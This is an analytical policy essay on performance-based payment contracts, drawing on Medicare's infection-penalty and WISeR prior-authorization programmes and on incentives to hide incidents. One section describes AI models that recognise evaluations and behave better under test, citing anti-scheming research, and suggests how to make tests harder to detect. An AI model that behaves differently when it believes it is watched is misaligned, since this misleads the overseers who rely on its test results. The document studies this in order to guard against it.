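In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain infections it considered preventable. Researchers tested the policy's effect with records that 398 hospitals and health systems had sent to a national infection-tracking network, which keeps its data separate from billing records. They compared two infections the policy covered with one it did not, from 2006 to early 2011.

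| Infection | Covered by the policy | Rate afterwards, as a multiple of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream, from a central line | Yes | 1.00 |
| Urinary tract, from a catheter | Yes | 1.03 |
| Pneumonia, from a ventilator | No | 0.99 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. All three rates had been falling long before the policy began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the policy's effect.

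One reason for the lack of effect may be that hospitals could avoid the loss by misreporting infections. Medicare still paid for infections that patients already had on arrival, and it was the hospital that reported whether this was the case. Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, estimate that each year hospitals wrongly reported more than 10,000 hospital-acquired infections as present on arrival. These made up 18.5 percent of paid claims for infections reported as present on arrival and cost Medicare about $200 million.

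The researchers could not see where patients had actually caught their infections, so they compared states. Some states already required detailed reports on hospital infections, with follow-up investigations and a risk of inspection. Hospitals in those states gave better care on most other measures and should have been better at spotting infections on arrival, so they should have reported fewer infections caught in hospital and more brought in. The claims contradicted this pattern, which points to misreporting in the states with weaker rules. The estimate depends on the researchers having adjusted well for how sick the patients were.

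Bastani and colleagues do not say that the misreporting was deliberate. Nurses record what happened, coders turn the notes into claims, and mistakes in that step may go uncorrected longer when they raise the hospital's payment. Either way, a hospital that codes carelessly keeps money it would lose by coding honestly.

In October 2014 Medicare began the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which cuts Medicare payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for infections and other avoidable harm. It penalised 724 hospitals in its first year. Researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing hospitals just over the penalty line with those just under it, which should differ only in the penalty. Penalised hospitals averaged 2.72 of the targeted conditions per 1,000 stays, compared with 2.06 at other hospitals. The penalty was associated with a change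 of −0.16 per 1,000 stays (95 percent confidence interval −0.53 to 0.20). The researchers also found no significant change in readmissions or deaths.

That range does not exclude an improvement of about a fifth at penalised hospitals, and the comparison cannot detect any effect the threat had on all hospitals. Later work gives little reason to expect an effect, though. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) used difference-in-differences on infections after two kinds of operation and found no significant effect up to September 2015. A study of Michigan hospitals led its senior author to question whether the programme should exist, according to the University of Michigan's *Federal program that punishes hospitals may not improve patient outcomes*. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) shows that changes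 in Medicare's scoring method affected which hospitals were penalised. Hospitals that cannot predict their scores cannot easily work out what an improvement is worth.

### Bonuses for a month without injuries

Injuries can also go unreported, so that nobody ever classifies them. Some employers pay a whole crew a bonus if nobody records an injury that month. A worker with a sprained wrist must then choose between reporting it and costing colleagues their bonus. The bonus mainly discourages reports of minor injuries, because deaths are much harder to hide. A site's records could therefore show injuries falling while deaths stay the same, which is one possible reason that Hallowell and colleagues found no link between the two in construction.

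The argument that such schemes suppress reports is stronger than the direct evidence for it. In 2012 GAO looked for research on the question and found little, none of it conclusive, although several experts it consulted saw a link. The infection studies show the same pressure to hide incidents on a larger scale, with better data. The benefits agency can remove this pressure on a vendor's staff by forbidding any bonus that depends on how few incidents they log.

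### AI systems that recognise a test

A hospital that codes an infection differently has either decided to do so or failed to notice, but an AI system may behave better under test without anyone at the vendor intending it. Developers train models on many artificial tasks and reward good results, so a model can learn to recognize such tasks and behave more carefully during them.

Volkswagen deliberately fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

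Training alone can lead AI models to behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and were less likely to hide information from users when they thought so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of automated audit conversations, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for the model. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Written remarks are an incomplete guide to whether a model has recognised a test, since it may not mention it.

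The effect on a scored evaluation can be large. In the earlier test of 1,000 invented applications, a good vendor's system fails about 20 and a bad vendor's about 40. Suppose the bad vendor's system recognises 700 as tests and fails only 1 percent of those, but fails 4 percent of the other 300. It will fail about 19, and the agency will pay the vendor as a good one even though its system makes twice as many mistakes on real applicants as a good vendor's.

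A bad score is still informative, because a system that fails even at its best will probably fail in use. So the agency can use tests to reject a system or block an update, but it should not pay a bonus for a high score. This also applies to the automated tests that GSA's clause allows.

To see whether a system treats tests differently, the agency can compare its error rate on test files with its error rate in random re-checks of similar live cases. The agency can make tests harder to recognise by sending them through the ordinary queue in the ordinary format, and by reusing real closed cases with the names and dates changed. Some difference in error rates can be innocent, because invented files are often tidier than real ones. To check this, the agency can have caseworkers decide both kinds of file without knowing which is which. If the caseworkers find both equally hard but the system's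 error rates still differ, the vendor should explain why.

The contract can forbid software that detects the agency's tests, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. It is harder to forbid a tendency to behave differently under test that the model picked up in training, because the integrator may not know about it. The contract can more realistically require the integrator to report anything it or the developer learns about how the model behaves under test.

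### Checks that the vendor does not control

**Random audits** have the best record. Bastani and colleagues cite research on an older practice, billing for more expensive diagnoses than patients had, which declined greatly after Medicare audited hospitals more. Audits have to be large enough, though. A manual review of 80 records at a single hospital system found rampant misreporting of infections, while another of a few hundred records across the country found very little.

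Re-checking a random 1,000 of the benefits agency's 30,000 refusals gives about a 3 percent chance of finding any one hidden incident. If a fault harms 40 families, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 74 percent. Random audits are therefore good at catching bad updates but usually miss single cases.

Targeted audits can cover some of that gap. Bayati told Medical Xpress (2019) that auditors should look first at hospitals with a high ratio of infections on arrival to infections caught in hospital. The equivalent at the benefits agency is the ratio of withdrawn applications to refusals. A high ratio doesn't prove gaming, since a hospital that treats many nursing-home residents will see more infections on arrival even if it reports honestly.

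According to supply-chain research that Bastani and colleagues also cite, a supplier that is audited more may put more effort into hiding problems and less into fixing them. Audits therefore work better when the agency also holds the logs. Hospitals write their own claims and ambulance services timed their own responses, so both could edit evidence that might count against them. If the agency stored a daily copy of the logs, a vendor could still write misleading entries but could not change them after a family complained. States with strict reporting rules came closest to this arrangement, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that hospitals in other states were more likely to miscode. The strict states combined detailed records, investigations and possible fines, so the study cannot show which of these accounts for the difference.

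**Paired measures** track a second number alongside the first, so that a vendor cannot improve one by damaging the other. Khera and colleagues call deaths a balancing measure for readmissions. The second measure needs enough money attached to it. Medicare's penalties for deaths were much smaller than its penalties for readmissions, which is partly why some researchers suspected that the readmissions penalty raised deaths. The agency's contract already pairs wrongful refusals with wrongful approvals, and it should add the number of applications undecided after 30 days. If a company earns more by denying care, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, its contract should charge it for wrongful denials.

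Each added measure reduces the payment tied to the others and gives the vendor another number to manage. Three or four pairs of measures are probably enough, and the agency can track other signs, such as the withdrawal ratio, without tying payment to them.

### One decision about whether to report

Suppose the contract uses the sliding scale, which deducts $100,000 for each serious incident after the tenth, up to $1 million. The agency has counted 12. An engineer at the vendor then finds a thirteenth incident, affecting a family that nobody at the agency knows about. Reporting it will cost the vendor $100,000. If the vendor keeps quiet and the agency has a 20 percent chance of finding the family anyway, the expected deduction is $20,000, so hiding the incident saves the vendor $80,000 on average.

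Reporting becomes the cheaper choice when

charge for a hidden incident × chance the agency finds it > cost of reporting it

| Chance the agency finds it | Smallest charge that works | Smallest charge if a prompt report costs only $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (random re-checks alone) | $3,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 20% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $125,000 | $62,500 |

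A heavier penalty for the incident itself makes hiding more attractive. If the deduction rose to $200,000 per incident, every figure in the second column would double. Bastani and colleagues make the same point about Medicare's plan to punish infections more severely. A single threshold creates an even stronger incentive to hide. With 15 incidents on record, the sixteenth costs $1 million, so at a 20 percent chance of discovery the charge for hiding it would have to exceed $5 million to deter hiding, which is more than a small integrator owns.

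A $500,000 charge would probably fail as liquidated damages because the agency's own loss is much smaller. The agency could instead pay out whatever remains of the $1 million withhold only if the vendor had reported, within five working days, every serious incident it knew of. With 12 incidents counted, $800,000 remains, and a 20 percent chance of losing it costs the vendor $160,000 on average, which is more than the $100,000 that reporting would cost.

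The condition weakens as incidents add up. After 15, only $500,000 of the year's withhold remains, and reporting an incident costs the vendor as much as hiding it. After 18, hiding is cheaper again. A vendor in serious trouble therefore has the most reason to stay silent when the agency most needs to know. To prevent this, the agency can make a hidden incident also cost the vendor its next year's withhold, or part of the $1 million bond that backs the warranty.

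**Payment for prompt reports** lowers the cost of an honest report, which is the other side of the inequality. The third column shows that halving this cost halves the charge the agency needs for hidden incidents. But a vendor that always reports promptly then loses only $50,000 per incident, so it has half the financial incentive to prevent one. If the vendor can pay the larger charge, the agency does better to keep the full charge for reported incidents and raise the charge for hidden ones. Small payments suit near misses, which the vendor can leave out of its reports at no cost. The agency should pay only for reports that reviewers accept as new, or it will receive hundreds of trivial ones.

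Reporting an incident can also cost the vendor future business. If a thirteenth report makes the agency 10 percent less likely to extend a contract that earns $1 million a year, the expected cost of reporting rises from the $100,000 deduction to $200,000. The agency can lower that cost by stating in advance that, in renewal decisions, it will treat a promptly reported incident more leniently than one it had to find.

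**Protecting whistleblowers** raises the chance of discovery at little expense. If there is a 30 percent chance that the engineer will tell the agency, the overall chance of discovery rises from 20 to 44 percent, and the necessary charge falls from $500,000 to about $227,000. US law already forbids federal contractors from punishing employees who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a substantial danger to public safety. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a knowingly false bill can receive a share of what the government recovers. The contract can add a reporting channel that bypasses the vendor's managers and extend the protection to subcontractors' staff.

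Whistleblowers help only when someone knows that a record is wrong, and much of the hospital miscoding may have been accidental and gone unnoticed. In a small integrator with three engineers on the account, managers will also guess who spoke, whatever the law says. The agency therefore cannot rely on tips and still has to re-check every refusal in the group where serious incidents occur, which makes discovery there almost certain.

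## Medicare's outcome payments to AI companies

Since January 2026, Medicare has paid technology companies a share of the money it saves when they deny requests for certain treatments, under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. WISeR closely resembles the benefits agency's contract, except that it pays companies for refusals. In both, private companies use AI to help decide who gets something from the government, and their pay depends on results.

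Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and has rarely made them ask for approval first. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington state, doctors must now either request approval for certain treatments or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose treatments that it considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. One company handles each state. In Ohio, the company is Innovaccer, which tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts, according to a slide presentation by Innovaccer and Ohio State Medical Association (2026). About 207,500 people in the six states received one of the targeted services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR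 Model* (2026), an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

### What a denial earns

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the method for calculating the company's fee, which comes to

fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is an estimate of the spending that a denial averts. For a request made before treatment, it is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in that state for the service and anything else billed with it, adjusted to current prices and excluding the patient's share. For a claim reviewed after treatment, CMS uses the denied amount. The discount is the share of claims for that service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps companies from earning money for savings that Medicare was making without them. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company that scores at least 85 out of 100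 on measures such as accuracy and speed, 95 percent for a score from 60 to 84, and 90 percent for anything lower.

Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a visit to implant a nerve stimulator in 2024, according to KFF. If a doctor requests the procedure and the discount is 10 percent, a figure assumed here for illustration, the averted spending is $15,480. A company with a good quality score keeps a full quarter of that, or $3,870, though its final payment depends on what the doctor does next.

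| What happens to the request | Company's fee | Medicare's payment for the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the first time | $0 | $17,200 |
| Denied, and nobody challenges it | $3,870 | $0 |
| The same, but the company's quality score is below 60 | $3,483 | $0 |
| Denied, then resubmitted and approved within 120 days | $0 | $17,200 |
| Denied, then resubmitted and approved after 120 days | $3,870 | $17,200 |
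| Denied, but the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | $0, after repaying any fee | $17,200 |

The fifth row seems to result from a drafting gap. The guide treats a request made after 120 days as a new one, and a later approval doesn't cancel the fee for the earlier denial. If the new request is approved, Medicare would spend $21,070 on a treatment that would have cost it $17,200 without the review. Under the guide's wording, the company might also earn a second fee by denying the new request. However, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* provides for only one payment per patient for a given service, and the companies' signed agreements override the guide.

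CMS has handled the timing of payment well. It settles each quarter at least 120 days after the quarter ends, when most resubmissions have come in. It may advance half of the expected fees. If a doctor wins an appeal after CMS has paid the fee, CMS deducts it from the company's next payment, or bills the company if there isn't one. The benefits agency's contract similarly combines withholding and clawback.

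### The pull toward denial

A company earns nothing for approving a request, even if approval is plainly right. Suppose it receives a valid request for a stimulator, and handling a challenge to a denial would cost it $200. If q is the chance that the denial is reversed in time, denying the request is profitable as long as

(1 − q) × $3,870 > q × $200

This holds until q reaches about 95 percent. For a treatment with a benchmark of $500, the fee is $112.50, and wrongful denials stop being profitable once about 36 percent of them are reversed. The incentive to deny wrongly is therefore greatest for expensive treatments, which may not be the most wasteful ones. It has probably shrunk for skin substitutes, because CMS separately cut its payment for them in 2026, from an average of $1,470 per square centimetre to about $127 for most uses.

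CMS argues that several safeguards offset this incentive. First, a licensed clinician must review every denial. That should stop the most obvious errors, but the clinician works for the company that earns the fee, and reviewers who see an AI system's recommendation tend to follow it.

Doctors can also resubmit a denied request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company pays for all of this work and can earn only one fee, so CMS says the company has a reason to decide correctly the first time. That incentive is small, since $200 is little next to $3,870. The same company decides the resubmission, so it loses its fee only if it reverses its own decision.

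Appeals go to someone outside the company, but only denied claims can be appealed, not denied requests. A doctor whose request is denied must provide the treatment and submit a claim that Medicare will deny before appealing. For a stimulator, that means risking about $17,200, which many doctors would not do. A relatively small number of appeals would therefore be weak evidence that the denials were right.

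The quality multiplier can cut a company's fees by at most a tenth. A company with the worst possible score could make up the loss by issuing 11 percent more denials. CMS has stronger powers outside the formula, including withholding payment and ending a company's participation. These threats should be credible, because CMS can end these arrangements more easily than most agencies could. Records it gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation include applications from 66 companies for the six places, and Medicare managed without these reviews until this year.

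The company also assesses which doctors can skip the reviews, and this affects its own income. Doctors qualify for the exemption if they send at least ten requests and have 90 percent of them approved. With ten stimulator requests, one denial leaves the doctor exempt, but a second keeps the doctor under review, where later denials can earn the company more fees. For cheap treatments, the company may instead gain from exempting doctors, because reviewing requests that are nearly always valid can cost more than the occasional fee brings in.

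The American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, told CMS that paying companies by the volume of denials creates a clear risk that patients will lose necessary care. GAO (2026) quotes this objection in a legal decision on WISeR, and contrasts the companies' pay with that of the regional contractors that process Medicare claims, which are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. Recovery auditors do earn a share of what they recover, but they work after treatment, so their mistakes cost hospitals money, whereas a WISeR company's mistake can leave a patient untreated.

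The counterargument is that doctors are biased too. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, written with the research association AcademyHealth, acknowledges that paying doctors for each service can encourage unnecessary orders, but thinks WISeR's barriers and delays are a bad remedy. A reviewer with a financial interest in denial does counteract a doctor with a financial interest in treatment. But nothing in the payment formula makes the two pressures balance at the medically correct decision, and the patient has no financial interest in either outcome.

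### What happened in the first months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the programme. The records include letters in which CMS complained to four of the six companies within three months of the launch. Hanson's Newsweek report, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes the letters and the two replies that CMS released.

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
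|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On 6 February, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | On 20 February, its online portal was still not working after a one-month extension | None released |
| Zyter, Arizona | On 27 February, it had sent no decision letters on requests | Blamed technical faults and a late start, and said that clinical review was unaffected |
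| Virtix Health, Washington state | On 17 March, it had sent blank or incomplete letters and shown "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

Late letters can also help a company keep its fee. The 120 days for a resubmission run from the date of the decision, so a late letter gives the doctor less time to challenge a denial before the fee is secure. Nobody has shown that any company delayed letters for this reason, and Zyter's explanation of a rushed start is plausible. The contract would still work better if the 120 days started when the doctor received the letter.

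Launching on schedule caused some of the program's problems. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request until the rest was ready. According to EFF, Innovaccer called this the only option because CMS would not delay the launch. Approving everything was the safe choice for patients, but it earned Innovaccer nothing under the payment formula. By mid-2026, Innovaccer was telling Ohio doctors that it had received substantially more requests than projected.

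EFF reports that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, though the target was 72 hours. CMS picked these treatments because it believes doctors overuse them, so high denial rates do not prove that the denials were wrong. Companies can also refuse a request for technical errors or missing papers, and the guide's conditions for payment do not separate these refusals from medical ones. A company can therefore earn a fee for denying a necessary treatment over a paperwork error if the doctor never corrects it. Independent clinicians would have to read the files to judge which denied treatments were necessary, and neither EFF nor Hanson gives results from such an audit.

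In feedback about Innovaccer, several doctors reported harm from delay, describing patients in severe pain who were waiting for decisions. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for treatments that patients used to receive within about two weeks. The hospitals have an interest in the result, and a senator who opposes WISeR published the survey, but the longer waits are consistent with CMS's own complaints. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

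CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that the findings concerned timeliness rather than the accuracy of the AI tools. The records show that CMS had already demanded a plan from Innovaccer in February and threatened to withhold its payments, although Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, a critical newsletter, called the letter to Virtix CMS's first acknowledgement that the programme was failing. None of these accounts reports that CMS has withheld money or removed a company.

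CMS acted most quickly on problems it could count. Missed deadlines and portal outages are easy to prove, and the agency demanded corrective plans for both. It raised questions about Virtix's pattern of denials in March, but the plan it later demanded was about speed. A company responding to these demands would focus on deciding faster, which helps patients only if the decisions are also right.

### The dispute in Congress

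Four Democratic senators asked GAO in December 2025 whether CMS should have sent WISeR to Congress before starting it. The Department of Health and Human Services argued that its notice announcing the programme was only guidance, but in May 2026 GAO found that the notice was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel new rules by a simplified procedure. GAO reasoned in part that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from Medicare's claims contractors to the companies, because the contractors must deny a claim whenever a company has refused it. GAO did not find that the companies were making bad decisions, and it called the programme's eventual effect on them unclear.

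On 16 July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to overturn WISeR. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill to bar federal funding for the programme. That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could end the programme.

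Lawmakers have also had trouble learning how the companies perform. Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democrats wrote to CMS in June to ask for more data. Britain's Procurement Act, described earlier, would normally require an authority to publish performance indicators for a contract of this size. WISeR is outside ordinary purchasing, since CMS described its payment method as an alternative to the usual acquisition-based approach.

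### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

On 26 October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published the first independent estimate of WISeR's effect, by Neprash and Barnett. They used electronic health records to compare the number of procedures in the six states with the number elsewhere. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the raw changes over the first six months.

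| Services | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not started | −2% | +5% |

The study estimates that, relative to other states, use fell about 15 percent for the injections and about 20 percent for the other targeted services. The third row covers services that never entered the programme. If something unrelated had been reducing use of all such treatments in the six states, use of these services should have fallen too. It did not change significantly, so WISeR probably caused most of the drop.

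The check is imperfect. CMS had postponed two procedures, deep brain stimulation and a treatment for narrowing of the spine, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. KFF found that together they make up less than 1 percent of spending on the planned services, so their numbers may be noisy. They also fell by about 7 percent relative to other states. If that gap reflected a real background trend, subtracting it from the raw figures would leave a drop of about 13 percent in each targeted group. The study could also understate the drop among traditional Medicare patients, because its records include other patients, to whom WISeR does not apply.

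The effect weakened between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned which documents the companies wanted. Or some patients whose approvals were stuck in the early backlogs may have had their procedures a few months later, in which case part of the first-quarter saving was temporary.

Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful, because their data do not distinguish necessary injections from unnecessary ones. To find harm, researchers would have to follow the patients, for example by tracking pain, later operations and emergency visits, or have independent doctors judge a random sample of denied requests. Six months is also too short for some harms to appear.

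The study provides even less evidence on whether paying for denials was a good idea. Some doctors probably stopped requesting services once they had to fill in forms. CMS pays no fee for requests that are never made, so the approval requirement would have produced those savings however CMS paid the reviewers. All six companies are paid under the same formula, so there is no comparison group. CMS could have learned much more by paying three of them a flat fee per review and comparing the results, although a comparison across only six states would be rough.

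### Harms with no price

WISeR meets several of the tests for outcome payments better than the benefits agency does. The companies control their decisions, the caseload is large enough to measure errors well, and CMS can leave the arrangement. But WISeR's payment formula rewards averted spending and barely penalizes mistakes.

| Harm | Effect on the company's pay |
|---|---|
| It wrongly denies a request and the patient gives up | It earns the full fee |
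| It wrongly denies a request and reverses itself within 120 days | It loses the fee but owes nothing for the delay |
| It takes weeks to decide | Its fees fall by at most 10 percent, through the quality score |
| It approves a wasteful treatment | It earns nothing, as with any approval |
| A patient's health worsens after a denial | None |

The first harm is the most serious because the formula rewards it. CMS could fix this by replacing the accuracy part of the quality multiplier with a charge for wrongful denials. Independent clinicians would review a random sample of each company's denials, including those it later reversed, and judge each one on the evidence the company had. CMS would then use the sample to estimate the company's total wrongful denials and deduct twice the fee for each.

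Suppose a company issues 1,000 stimulator denials in a quarter, each worth $3,870 to it, and reverses 200 of them in time. It earns $3,096,000. The clinicians re-read 400 of the 1,000 and find 40 wrong, which implies about 100 wrongful denials in total. Under the present formula, even the lowest quality score would cost the company $309,600. The new term would cost it 100 × $7,740, or $774,000.

The effect on each decision matters more than the total. An extra wrongful denial now earns the company up to $3,870. The new term would also add an average of $7,740 to the deduction, so the company would lose money on the denial even if the patient never complained. If the company was unsure about a request and expected no challenge, it would gain by denying it only if the chance of being wrong was below one half. If the charge were four times the fee instead of twice, that chance would have to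 be below one quarter. CMS could therefore adjust how much benefit of the doubt patients get by changing the size of the charge.

The deduction would still depend partly on luck. With 400 files and a 10 percent error rate, the estimate could easily be 7 to 13 percent, so the deduction could range from about $550,000 to $1 million. Bigger samples would narrow this range, and at $200 a file, re-reading 400 would cost only $80,000. The larger drawback is that a company would start approving doubtful requests to avoid the charge. CMS would also need to sample approvals to catch wasteful treatments that the company let through.

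CMS should not choose the clinicians alone, because it also benefits from denials. If nobody challenges the stimulator denial, Medicare saves $17,200 and pays a fee of $3,870, for a net gain of $13,330. CMS therefore has some reason not to look hard for wrongful denials. A benefits agency under pressure to cut spending would have the same conflict, so in both cases an outside body should choose the sample and publish the error rate.

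### Paying for better health

Medicare is also testing payments that depend on patients getting better. CMS announced its ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) in December 2025. The test is planned to last ten years, with the first period set to begin in July 2026. It covers organisations that use technology, such as apps and wearable devices, to help people manage conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. They receive regular payments for each patient, and the full amount depends on how many of their patients reach measured health goals, such as lower blood pressure.

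A WISeR company can earn more only by denying treatment, and it keeps its fee if the patient then stops trying to get that treatment. An ACCESS provider can earn more by helping patients. If a patient stops using the provider's app, the patient will probably miss the goal, which may reduce the provider's pay if CMS counts people who drop out.

Suppose, using invented figures, that CMS pays a provider $400 a year for each of 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, and half the money depends on results. The provider could then earn up to $200,000 a year for improving its patients' health. It would gain from better reminders and quicker changes of medicine, but it could also gain from recruiting people who were likely to improve anyway. People often seek help after an unusually high reading, and their next readings tend to be lower even without treatment. Without a comparison group, CMS would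 pay for some of that natural improvement. Readings that patients take at home on the provider's own device are another problem, because the provider would hold the records that determine its pay.

It is too early to know whether ACCESS works, because patients who joined in July 2026 will not complete a year of care until July 2027. Even good average results would not reveal rare harms. If an app gave one patient in 5,000 dangerous advice about medicine, the share of patients reaching their goals and the resulting payment would hardly change.
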